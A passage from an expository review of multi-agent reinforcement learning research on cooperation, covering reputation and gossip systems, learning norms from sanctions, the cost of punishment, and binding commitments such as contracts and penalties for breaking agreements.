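where U is the payoff the agent actually received and S is what it would have received against a copy of itself. A policy that always cooperates gets b − c = 4 against its copy, and one that always defects gets 0. Against other agents, with their behaviour held fixed, the cooperator is worse off by 1. At α = 0.6, cooperating therefore comes out ahead by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. The paper isn't consistent about whether a higher α means more introspection or less, but with the weights swapped the margin is 2. In both cases agents have a reason to cooperate even if nobody ever looks at a label, so this remedy is weak evidence for reputation as such.

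Introspection alone raised cooperation to at most about 75%. Some agents learned to help those labeled "good", while others learned to help those labeled "bad". The labels have no built-in meaning, so either convention can work, but only if everyone uses the same one. Combining introspection with 5% fixed discriminators led agents to adopt a shared convention and raised cooperation to at least 90%.

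Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, has produced more encouraging results. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained such agents on a two-player public goods game with a varying multiplication factor. Depending on the factor, cooperating was individually best, the game was a dilemma, or cooperating was pointless. The agents observed the factor with noise, which reduced cooperation, but stern judging promoted it both in the dilemmas and in the games where interests coincided. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the better results to the neural network. Training on some games where cooperating was individually best may have given Orzan and colleagues' agents an advantage that the tabular learners lacked.

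### Reputation in Cleanup

Cleanup has no single act of cooperation for a four-bit rule to assess, so a reputation there has to measure an amount. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, gave each agent a contribution score. At every step the old score shrinks by 3%, and an agent that cleans at that step adds 1. Cleaning therefore loses half its weight after about 23 steps. The agent's learning reward is its reward from the game plus

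−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is now the agent's own score and c̄ is the group average. The weights varied between agents, with averages of about 2.7 for α and 0.18 for β. An agent one unit below the average loses 2.7 per step, nearly the value of three apples. An agent one unit above it loses only 0.18, which stands for a dislike of being exploited. The term can never be positive, so an agent still has to collect apples to earn anything.

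McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents for each of two conditions and tested them in groups of five. Agents in the identifiable condition received information about every group member's contributions, while those in the anonymous condition detected other agents' cleaning only within nine squares.

The experiment also had 120 human participants, again in groups of five, who played seven episodes per condition for money. In the identifiable condition every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had contributed. In the anonymous condition the other players all looked alike, and participants saw only their own bar.

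Identification changed the behaviour of agents and people in the same directions. The table gives F ratios, which compare the difference between conditions with the variation within them. A higher ratio means a clearer difference, though not necessarily a larger one. All eight differences are highly significant.

| Measure | When identifiable | F ratio, agents | F ratio, people |
|---|---|---|---|
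| Contributions | Higher | 1090.7 | 199.4 |
| Collective return | Higher | 2030.3 | 89.4 |
| Taking turns at the river | More | 758.3 | 29.4 |
| Dividing the river into territories | Less | 432.0 | 138.4 |

The agents' rise in contributions is nearly built in, because their designers gave them an aversion to falling behind the group and the anonymous condition withholds much of the information that triggers it. The turn-taking is more informative, because the reward term doesn't specify when or where to clean, and people also took turns. In both experiments, groups that took turns more earned more.

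The human data are the better evidence that reputation matters, since nobody programmed the participants to care about it. But the identifiable condition added both recognisable players and a running scoreboard, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Players could also fine each other, and identification makes it easier to fine the right person. In a later paper from the same group on the same task, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do not claim that reputation necessarily explains the human behaviour, and they acknowledge that other models may fit it. They add that earlier algorithms that cooperate in Cleanup would probably not respond to anonymity, because those algorithms do not depend on identifying individuals.

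The participants' scores also show that their dilemma came from greed rather than fear, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' diagram for trained agents. Group members averaged 372 apples each when everyone cooperated and 110 when everyone defected. A lone cooperator averaged 150, so cleaning was no worse than joining the defectors.

### Rules that agents learn for themselves

McKee and colleagues decided in advance what counts as good conduct. For agents to learn this themselves, someone has to judge their behaviour and have an incentive to learn how. Anastassacos and colleagues tested this by having a randomly chosen third agent label both players after each encounter, with no reward for doing so. The agents learned to defect so quickly that the labels never acquired a meaning. Even when half the population were fixed discriminators, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding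 introspection raised this to 80%, and in about 75% of cases the agents then settled on image scoring.

Ren and colleagues' method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), ties the judge's own reward to the judgement. Agents sit on a grid and play with their four neighbours. Each has one policy for acting and another for evaluating, and learning proceeds as follows:

1. Each agent sees its own and its neighbours' reputations, then cooperates or defects.
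2. Each neighbour scores the agent's conduct. A running average of these scores becomes the agent's reputation, between 0 and 1.
3. The agent's learning reward becomes βr + (1 − β) × reputation × r, where r is its payoff from the game.
4. The agent updates its acting policy on that reward, and the group plays again.
5. The agent updates its evaluation policy according to the reward it collected in this new round of play, after its neighbours had changed their behaviour.

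The last step resembles LIO, in which agents also learn to influence others by looking at what happens after the others adapt. The step gives an agent a reason to score its neighbours in whatever way makes them treat it better.

Suppose β is one half, mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 1, and exploiting a cooperator gives 1.5. A defector with a reputation of 0 keeps 0.75, while a cooperator with a reputation of 1 keeps the full 1, so cooperating is better. But the formula scales losses as well as gains. In the running example, where no payoff is above zero, mutual cooperation would be worth −1 to an agent with a perfect reputation and −0.5 to one with the worst, so a bad reputation would be an advantage. Ren and colleagues avoid most of this problem by setting the payoff for mutual defection at 0 and for mutual cooperation at 1. An exploited cooperator can still have a negative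 payoff, and a good reputation then makes its loss larger.

LR2 stabilised cooperation in grid tests of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Snowdrift Game (also called Chicken), which used a range of temptation and sucker payoffs. It worked partly because cooperators formed clusters. The clustering needs fixed neighbours, so it wouldn't carry over to a population that mixes freely.

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COOPER, a method without a reputation bonus. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every agent, and a network determines whose scores each agent receives. At each step, a gossip module combines an agent's scores with those of its network neighbours. The agent then meets a random partner and acts on the combined scores, including an estimate of its own standing.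 Afterwards, an interaction module revises the agent's score for the partner based on their last two encounters.

During training, the acting policy instead learns from the scores as they stand after the encounter, so the reward gradient passes back through the policy into the interaction module and then into the gossip module. Both modules learn to produce scores that help the agent choose actions that earn more reward. An accurate score benefits the agent that holds it, whereas a judge in the decentralised experiment of Anastassacos and colleagues gained almost nothing from an accurate label.

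Song and colleagues train agents using rewards from the environment and a penalty for moving away from their neighbours' average opinion, so their description of the learning as driven entirely by environmental rewards is not quite right. The penalty doesn't define good conduct, but it pushes agents towards agreeing on it, which is part of what a shared rule requires.

The experiments used the donation game and the Coin Game, with ten agents and 50 steps per episode. The baselines were a standard policy gradient method (PPO), LR2, Smit and Santos's learners with stern judging, and a version of the introspective agents. COOPER adapted to co-players with existing reputation rules, and when all agents used it, cooperation and a shared assessment rule emerged together. Song and colleagues report this for fully connected, small-world and scale-free networks. In scale-free networks, a few hubs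 have many neighbours and most agents, the leaves, have very few.

The design implies that hubs will judge other agents more accurately than leaves do. Partners meet at random regardless of the network, so hubs and leaves gather about the same amount of first-hand experience. But agents also adjust their opinions towards those of their neighbours. A hub moves towards an average of many views, in which individual mistakes largely cancel, while a leaf with one neighbour moves towards that neighbour's view, including its mistakes. The interaction module can correct a leaf's wrong score, but only for partners the leaf has met. A hub's own opinion also reaches far more agents.

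*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difficulty of linking a good deed to its reward. When an agent gives something to a partner, the gift affects what the partner reports, the report affects how third parties treat the agent, and how they treat the agent affects their own reputations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes only a later reward, mixed with the effects of everything else. In this method, the agent models how its co-players give and report, using only what it can observe in public. It then uses calculus to compute the effect of each of its actions through this chain.

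If a recipient reports exactly how much the agent gave, and the next donor gives the reported amount, then in the running example giving one more unit lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and later raises it by 2. An agent that learns from experience alone observes the loss immediately but has to detect the later gain in noisy rewards. The reciprocity gradient includes both terms from the start, provided that the models of the co-players are accurate.

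In a donation game with gifts of any size from 0 to 1, the agent reached 99% of the return from full cooperation. It did equally well when given access to the co-players' real policies. Three standard methods for continuous actions (DPG, DDPG and TD3) and LR2 all ended up responding to every co-player in the same way in every setting that called for discrimination.

However, the agent was the only learner. Its co-players followed fixed versions of simple standing or stern judging, so a good reputation already had a definite meaning and value. The result is impressive for an agent joining an established reputation system, like a new seller on a rating platform, but it leaves open whether a population of such agents would build one from nothing. The comparison also puts LR2 at a disadvantage, because its evaluators learn by changing their neighbours' behaviour, and here that behaviour was fixed.

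### Errors and private disagreement

The calculations so far used only correct labels. Suppose instead that everyone discriminates and each new public label flips with some small probability. Under image scoring, when a bad agent meets a good one, the bad agent cooperates and becomes good, while the good agent defects and becomes bad. Two bad agents defect against each other and stay bad. Only errors therefore change the number of bad labels. Since either label is equally likely to flip, half of all labels end up bad, however rare the errors are, and cooperation falls to 50%.

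Under stern judging, each mistake lasts one round. A bad agent becomes good by cooperating with a good partner, and the partner stays good by defecting against it. Two bad agents that defect against each other both become good. At the error rate of one in a thousand that Anastassacos and colleagues used, about 99.9% of labels would therefore be good.

Errors also make a good reputation less valuable. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) accounts for errors by replacing the intended assessment rule with an effective one that gives the probability of a good label. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) similarly lets each of the four bits be any probability. If labels flip with probability μ, cooperating with a good partner earns a good label with probability 1 − μ, and defecting earns one with probability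 μ. The advantage of cooperating is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2μ, and the condition for cooperation under stern judging becomes γ(1 − 2μ) > c/b. If one label in ten is wrong, cooperation in the running example requires a γ above 0.625.

All this assumes that everyone sees the same label, even if it is wrong. If agents keep private opinions, stern judging loses much of its advantage. Suppose Y thinks X is good and helps it, while Z thinks X is bad. Z sees Y helping a bad agent and marks Y down, so the two now disagree about Y as well. Image scoring avoids this problem because Z needs to know only that Y helped. A designer who expects private opinions therefore can't rely on the error calculation alone to choose a rule. Ren and colleagues found that disagreement could help or hinder cooperation, depending on the strength of the dilemma.

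### Gossip and the work of judging

Gossip can reduce disagreement by spreading opinions. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) applies this idea to agents built on language models. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) studied reinforcement learners that each averaged their opinions with those of everyone within a given distance. They varied that distance from zero to the whole population. Fixed rules determined which behaviour the agents approved of, and each agent's learning reward included its reputation, a number between −1 and 1.

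In a Prisoner's Dilemma with 15 agents, randomly reassigned to groups of five, agents without reputation always defected. With reputation, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, and how far gossip spread made little difference. The reputation bonus alone could explain this, because it would make cooperation more rewarding even if other agents treated defectors no differently. Defecting gained an agent 1 per round, but a steady cooperator's reputation tends towards 1 and a steady exploiter's towards −1, a difference of 2.

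The reach of gossip mattered more in Commons Harvest, with ten agents. The average return, counting only apples, was about 50 without reputation and above 110 with it. Sharing opinions with everyone gave the highest return and the most sustainable harvest, but also the least equal one. Wu and Silva suggest that every other agent then aims its beam at an agent with a bad reputation, which has little chance to recover. Limiting gossip to agents within five squares kept most of the sustainability gain without making the harvest less equal.

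Wu and Silva assume that agents report their opinions truthfully, and COOPER agents pass on their scores automatically. Self-interested agents might lie. Under stern judging, an agent that falsely calls a generous partner bad can refuse to help it at their next meeting, if the label lasts until then. The agent keeps its own good label and the payoff of 1 it would have given up by helping. Lin and colleagues let an agent choose its reports for its own benefit, but only among co-players whose reports follow fixed rules, so their result does not show what happens when all agents gossip strategically.

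Even honest judging can suffer from free riding. In a randomly matched population of ten, an agent that wrongly clears a defector meets that defector in only one round in nine, so others bear most of the harm. This problem is weaker in LR2, where judges keep playing with the neighbours they judge, and in COOPER, where agents use their own scores. But in all of these systems, agents give up no time or reward to judge and report. If they had to, each would do best to leave the watching to others, just as each agent in Cleanup does best to let others clean the river.

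## How do agents learn a norm from who gets punished?

To follow a norm, an agent must learn which behaviours its group punishes, rather than which individuals have a bad reputation. A norm here is a shared pattern of behaviour sustained by a shared pattern of punishment. A sanction is an action that lowers another agent's reward in response to that agent's behaviour.

Sanctions inform onlookers as well as deterring their target. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a penalty mainly teaches the agent that receives it. To learn from sanctions against others, an agent must know about them and be able to infer a rule from them.

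### The Classifier Norm Model

The best-developed system of this kind is the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), which Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) presented in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Its agents punish each other with a zapping beam. An agent has a sanctioning opportunity whenever another agent is in range. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all sanctioning opportunities, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Agents don't need access to each other's rewards or policies.

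Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that takes the potential punisher's view and outputs the probability Ψ that the group would punish in that situation. The agent's policy receives this prediction as an extra input, and its learning reward gains a term:

- +α if the agent punishes and Ψ is at least 0.5,
- −β if the agent punishes and Ψ is below 0.5,
- 0 if the agent does not punish.

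This term teaches agents to punish what the group punishes. They also learn to avoid that behaviour, because being zapped carries a penalty. A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

The loop amplifies small differences in punishment. Early in training, agents zap almost at random. The classifier trains on samples of 32 punished and 1,024 unpunished opportunities, and the two samples carry equal weight, so an ideal classifier outputs at least 0.5 for any situation in which agents punish more often than average. Suppose half the opportunities involve idle agents and half involve workers, and agents happen to zap idle agents 4% of the time and workers 2%. The average is 3%, so the classifier's output Ψ is about 0.57 for idle agents and 0.40 for workers. Zapping idle agents now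 earns a reward of α, while zapping workers incurs a penalty of β. The gap in zapping rates widens, the next batch of data shows the difference more clearly, and idle agents learn that working avoids most zaps. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

When the norm succeeds, hardly anyone is idle, so the classifier gets few examples of idleness and may forget that the group punishes it. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore stop training the classifier after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When they kept training it, the group's return rose sharply and then fell. They could not establish why, but they suggest two possible explanations: the classifier forgets the norm, or agents still zap some cooperators by accident and the classifier learns to recommend it. The equal weighting makes the second explanation plausible, since some situations will always draw more punishment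 than average, even if all the remaining punishment is noise.

### Planting, cleaning and visible free riders

Vinitsky and colleagues tested CNM in two games where agents have to agree on a goal as well as share the work. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries, and can replant any berry in another colour. Half the agents get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even three-way split. But the agents disagree about which colour to choose, and all of them would rather eat than plant. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which cleaning helps only if agents concentrate on one kind.

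The baseline agents used the same learning algorithm, a policy gradient method called A3C, without the reward for punishing. In 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest, CNM groups planted more than half the field in one colour on average and earned more than the baseline. In ten runs of the cleaning game, they concentrated on one kind of pollution and again earned more. These earnings include the losses from being zapped but exclude the added reward, so that reward doesn't inflate the gain. CNM agents zapped about as often as baseline agents in the first game and more often in the second, so the improvement must have come from how they used the zaps.

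In further tests on the cleaning game, agents that learned only from sanctions they witnessed still beat the baseline, though by less than agents with the full public record. CNM also kept most of its advantage when α and β were both 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple.

However, both games make violations unusually easy to see. An agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and can turn grey if it eats without working, so a single image is enough to identify a free rider. In Allelopathic Harvest, this colouring rule led agents to recolour berries rapidly so that others wouldn't mistake them for free riders, and Vinitsky and colleagues changed the rule to stop this. The results are good evidence that agents can learn norms about visible conduct, but the classifier takes only one frame as input and would miss a violation that takes several steps to recognise.

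### Who pays for punishment?

Punishing takes time or reward. In the running example, suppose an agent can give up k to take p from a defector. If p is above 1 and punishment is certain, defecting is unprofitable. But only the punisher loses k, while everyone who later meets the reformed defector benefits. Each agent therefore prefers that others do the punishing, which is called the second-order free-rider problem. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) adds that punishers also risk retaliation. In a public goods game that *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) analyses, agents that contribute without punishing always earn more than those that contribute and punish defectors.

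One answer is to punish agents that fail to punish. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya et al., 2025) uses Axelrod's term "metanorm" for such a rule. But enforcing a metanorm also reduces the enforcer's own payoff, so the same problem returns one level up. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019) calls this the "no-free-lunch" property of social dilemmas.

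Non-punishers are also hard to spot when nobody is defecting. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) studies a punishment fund that agents pay into beforehand, which makes non-payers easy to identify. In its model, the fund survives only if non-payers also face sanctions severe enough to stop them from prevailing. Contracts with fines agreed in advance avoid peer punishment by leaving enforcement to an outside authority.

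CNM rewards agents for punishing. The reward α compensates an agent for the time it spends aiming and firing, so the group doesn't need to penalize agents that fail to punish. This assumes an incentive to punish instead of explaining how one could arise. Like a social preference, the added reward lasts only as long as every designer keeps it. An agent without it would still obey the norm, because the others punish violations, but it could eat apples instead of enforcing. If every designer removed the reward, no agent would have a reason to enforce the norm. Selfish agents may still zap rivals to compete for food, but they won't choose targets based on what the group disapproves of.

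Vinitsky and colleagues state this assumption and base it on research suggesting that people are motivated to punish what their group condemns. The reward can also be small, as in Allelopathic Harvest, where α was 0.2, a fifth of the value of the least rewarding berry. CNM also gets agents to agree on what to punish. Baseline agents in that game zapped about as often as CNM agents but earned less.

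### A pointless rule as practice

In CNM, agents have to work out the norm while they learn to enforce it. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) separated these two tasks by choosing the norm themselves. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, collected berries worth 4 points each. Berries were plentiful, so this was not a social dilemma. The task was hard because one colour was poisonous and took effect only 100 steps later, when it cut the value of further berries to 1 point. By then an agent had eaten many other berries and could hardly tell which one was responsible.

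One condition had no rules. In another, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and the other agents saw any agent that ate it change colour. In the third, a harmless berry was also taboo. An agent that fired the beam lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. If the target had broken a taboo, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

Agents with one taboo learned to avoid the poison because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effect, while agents without rules never learned to avoid it. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stretches and found that groups with an additional, pointless taboo earned significantly more than groups with one taboo in the fourth and fifth stretches, after correcting for the ten comparisons.

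Adding a second taboo makes both easier to learn because skill at punishing carries over from one rule to another. Agents chase and hit an offender the same way whichever berry it ate, but to obey a taboo they must learn to recognise that particular berry. Two taboos produce more offenders early in training, so agents get more practice at punishing. They then punish offences faster and more reliably, which helps agents learn both taboos. Later in training, groups with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with one, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden.

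To check what individuals had learned, Köster and colleagues also placed single agents in a room containing only one object. Agents trained with the pointless rule were quicker to punish a marked player and more reluctant to eat the poison. Differences between the conditions support the explanation better than differences among populations within each condition. In populations with one taboo, more punishment early in training correlated with less poisoning later (−0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

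*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already shown, in a formal model, that groups with more pointless rules earn more reward if the rules themselves don't reduce it. In that model, the rules help agents judge whether their group enforces rules. The berry experiment is a harder test because its pointless rule does reduce reward. But the experimenters gave agents a reward worth nearly four berries for punishing an offender, so the result concerns learning to punish when punishment is rewarded. They say they have not shown that punishment would evolve.

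### Inferring norms from ordinary behaviour

Agents can also infer a norm without seeing any punishment. If a hungry agent walks past an apple on another agent's land, a rule against taking it is a likely explanation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that reason this way about 68 candidate rules. These include prohibitions, such as one against taking apples from another agent's territory, and obligations, such as one requiring agents in the cleaner role to clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted.

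For each rule, an agent multiplies its current belief by the probability of what it has just seen if the rule held, then rescales so the probabilities add to one. It gets this probability by planning from the other agent's position, assuming that others mostly pursue their own reward within the rules. Suppose an agent would walk past the apple 20% of the time without the rule and 90% of the time with it. Each time an observer sees the agent walk past, the odds that the rule exists rise by a factor of 4.5. An observer that starts 5% confident is over 95% confident after four such observations.

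In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error need millions. By the end it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, which works out at roughly four real rules and nine false ones. It inferred some false rules because it mistook the absence of an action for obedience to a rule. For example, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted, because regular cleaning kept pollution below that level and it never saw anyone move above it. Other false rules overlapped with real ones, because the method updates its belief in each rule separately. The newcomer also often rejected the real rule that farmers must pay cleaners, because that duty was so hard to fulfil.

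Groups earned more, and fewer apple fields died, when the five rules were in force. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived only 50 steps before new ones replaced them. Obligations faded even when agents lived 600 steps, partly because each obligation applied to a single role and gave newcomers few examples to learn from.

No agent in these experiments punishes another, so none can free ride on enforcement. The designers give each agent an internal penalty for breaking any rule it believes exists. An agent without that penalty could learn the rules just as quickly and ignore them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan reply that designers can often build machines that want to comply, and that sanctions matter when designers can't control the motives of other agents. A sanction would then give agents evidence that a rule exists and a reason to obey it.

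*NormGym* (2026) combines the two sources of information. A newcomer sees everyone's actions and every public sanction, and loses a fixed amount of reward whenever it breaks a hidden norm. The norm itself determines the sanctions, so the newcomer has to infer and obey it but never has to enforce it.

### Punishment that stops when it fails

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) reject CNM's reward for punishing as unrealistic. In their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), punishing always lowers the punisher's own reward. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of a co-player's actions would hurt the agent's own reward most. The network assigns a probability to each possible action, and any action with more than an equal share of the probability counts as a defection. More harmful actions receive heavier punishment.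 In a public goods game with partial contributions, agents who contributed nothing received the full penalty, those who made the two partial contributions received 79% and 70% of it, and those who contributed fully received none.

APC also adjusts how often an agent punishes. It divides play into time windows and counts punishment as having failed in a window if the co-player's defections neither fell nor were already rare. The probability of punishing a defection is one minus the share of past windows in which punishment failed. For instance, after one failure in four windows, an agent punishes a defection with probability 0.75.

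The table gives the total reward from the environment, averaged over five training runs, for APC and for two reduced versions of it.

| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full APC | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained defection network | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Punishes every defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from identifying defections correctly. The adaptive probability hardly matters when all agents use APC, because they soon stop defecting. It does matter against opponents that always defect, because APC then punishes less often and loses less reward by punishing.

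APC learned fastest in the Coin Game and, according to Tang and colleagues, significantly outperformed the baselines across the four games. The baselines included LOLA, D3C and a version of CNM. In the Coin Game, the two CNM agents ended up punishing every action and collecting no coins. This is a weakness of rewarding punishment, because β deters only punishment that contradicts the classifier and has no effect if the classifier labels every action as punishable. But Tang and colleagues cite a later paper by Yaman and others for their CNM baseline, so it may differ from the original design. The Coin Game also has only two players, so there is no wider group to set a standard.

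APC does not solve the second-order problem either. Its agents learn how to play, but a fixed formula decides when they punish and how hard, so they can't learn to leave punishment to others. The paper's proof that APC leads to cooperation in a public goods game depends on this. In the proof, an agent pays the same expected cost b for punishing others whether it contributes or not, so b cancels out of the comparison. With five players, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3, contributing is better by

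3/5 − 1 + 4δ,

where δ is the fine each of the other four players imposes on a defector. Any fine above 0.1 is enough. But an owner who switched off the punishment formula would save b and still enjoy everyone else's cooperation.

### Harmful norms and wasted punishment

CNM amplifies whatever pattern of punishment appears first, whether or not it is good for the group. In Allelopathic Harvest, some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents eat everything that grows, and a one-colour field grows one berry per unit of time, a blue field yields a reward of 1 per unit of time. A red field yields 1.5 on average, because half the agents get 2 per berry. An even three-way split yields at most 5/9, even if every berry goes to an agent that likes it best. The blue norm is therefore better than no coordination but a third worse than settling on either of the other colours.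 Other agents zap an agent that starts planting red, and because the classifier has stopped learning, the behaviour it marks for punishment can't change. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games CNM might only ever arrive at harmful or deeply unfair norms.

Bad norms can also arise without punishment. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started three agents with no established rules, the agents converged on a shared set, but many of the rules served no purpose. The likely cause is the agents' internal aversion to breaking rules, which leads them to obey rules they believe in whether or not they gain from them.

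Enforcing even a useful norm uses up some reward. In the running example, each agent that switches from defecting to cooperating raises welfare by 1, while each sanction lowers it by k + p. With a fine of 1.1 and a cost of 0.5, a sanction lowers welfare by 1.6, so it must prevent at least two defections to produce a net gain. In the berry experiment, every justified punishment lowered the group's total reward by 20 points, and a poisoned agent lost 3 points on each later berry. Punishing an agent for eating poison therefore raised the total only if it prevented that loss on about seven berries. Punishing an agent for eating the harmless berry prevented no such losses directly, so it could raise the total only through the practice it gave.

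In both the berry experiment and the CNM tests, groups with norms did better overall, even after these losses. Tang and colleagues report rewards that exclude both fines and the reward agents lose by imposing them. In the Coin Game, each full punishment reduces the rewards of the punisher and its target by 1.1 each. This omission matters little once agents have stopped defecting, but the learning curves don't show how much reward they lost before then.

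## What can agents gain by binding their future actions?

Punishment comes only after an agent has defected, and it usually lowers the punisher's own reward. If agents could commit to cooperating before they act, and something enforced the commitment, there would be no defection to punish. This would not require changing any rewards.

### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose one agent in the running example announces that it will cooperate. It still does better by defecting when it acts, so its partner has no reason to believe the announcement.

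Binding only one agent doesn't help either. If an agent can't go back on its promise to cooperate, its partner still defects, and the bound agent ends up with −3 instead of −2. Committing to cooperate only with probability p reduces the loss, but the partner still defects and the bound agent gets −2 − p.

One-sided commitment benefits the agent that commits in some other games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which a leader raises its payoff from 2 to 3.5 by committing to a mixture of actions, even though one of its actions is best whatever the follower does. The leader gains because the follower sees the commitment and responds differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the follower's best response is always to defect, so a leader gains nothing by committing.

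A conditional commitment works there. One agent binds itself to cooperate if its partner also commits to cooperate, and to defect otherwise. The partner now gets −1 by joining and −2 by refusing, so it joins. The agent that made the offer risks nothing, since a refusal leaves it with the −2 it would have got anyway.

Such commitments can become circular, because each refers to the other. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, note that the set of possible conditional commitments is recursive and potentially infinite. One solution is program equilibrium, in which agents submit programs that can read each other's source code. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the early versions achieved full cooperation in one-shot games but needed the code to match exactly. An extra blank line in one of two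 otherwise identical programs would therefore make them defect against each other. Designers of learning agents have mostly used simpler protocols, in which agents make matching offers, consent to a common plan or delegate their decisions.

### Matching offers

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which the total reward is constant. In a three-player game of this kind, two players can still gain at the third's expense by working together. The game contains an alliance dilemma if fixing the third player's policy leaves the other two facing a social dilemma. Among 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player, 54% contained an alliance dilemma. Only 12% also met the condition 2R > T + S.

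In the three-player game Matching, a player whose action differs from both others gets 0 and the other two get 1/2 each. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3. When one player always repeats the same action, the other two do best if they both choose the opposite. But an agent that does this alone gets 0, while copying the fixed player never earns less than choosing the opposite. Agents trained by policy gradient learned to copy the fixed player unless they started exactly at the better solution.

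In Gifting, a longer game unrelated to Lupu and Precup's gifting mechanism, three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player must either give one of its chips to another player or discard it. Whoever has the most chips at the end gets a reward of 1, which tied winners share. Giving a chip away only helps a rival, so always discarding is a subgame perfect equilibrium and gives each player 1/3. Two players who trade chips can get 1/2 each, but each is tempted to take the other's chip and give nothing back. Independent learners ended up discarding. When a bot that copied the first player's gifts replaced the second player, the first player learned to give.

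Hughes and colleagues then added a contract channel. At each step an agent may offer a contract that names a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two agents offer the same contract, the environment enforces it by blocking all their other actions. Each agent's network has one output for moves and another for offers, and the game's reward is the only training signal for both.

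When two of the three agents could use contracts, they consistently reached a two-way draw and left the third with nothing. When all three could, they competed for partners, so their rewards fluctuated. They still signed more contracts and discarded fewer chips as training went on. Over 50 test games, agents that signed more contracts also collected more chips, but this correlation is weak evidence that contracts help, since a contract to exchange gifts delivers a chip by definition. The test with two contracting agents is more convincing, but it can't show that contracts raise social welfare, because rewards in Gifting always add up to 1 and the pair gained only what the third agent lost.

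### Penalties for breaking an agreement

Blocking an agent's other actions is a drastic way to enforce a contract, so Hughes and colleagues also tried a penalty. Agents had six steps to do what they had promised and received a penalty of 1 if they failed. This made learning harder because agents act almost at random early in training and often break their contracts. They learn not to sign any, and by the time they could keep a contract, they have stopped offering them. To prevent this, the environment picked a random contract and made each of the two agents offer it with a probability of at least one half. The agents first agreed not to give each other chips and only later agreed to exchange them. They gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because they didn't always keep their contracts.

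The size of the penalty matters too. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) simulates four identical countries that choose climate policies every year from 2016 to 2085. Before acting, each country promises methane cuts to every other country and requests cuts in return. A country that accepts an agreement and then falls short receives a fixed penalty. The table gives ranges over three training runs. Total reward is the sum of all four countries' rewards, excluding penalties, and the last column gives a country's average accepted effort, from 0 to 1.

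| Penalty | Total reward | Accepted effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | – |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 0.00 to 0.32 |

When all four countries follow a fixed policy of equal effort, they score −87.1. Without a penalty, the countries could sign agreements and ignore them, and they scored worse than this baseline. With a low penalty they beat the baseline, although they still broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments. The medium penalty ended the violations. Under the high penalty, countries kept their commitments but signed only modest ones. The evidence that the high penalty lowered reward is weaker than the evidence that it made commitments less ambitious, because there were only three runs and the best high-penalty run came close to the others.

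### Propose, commit, act

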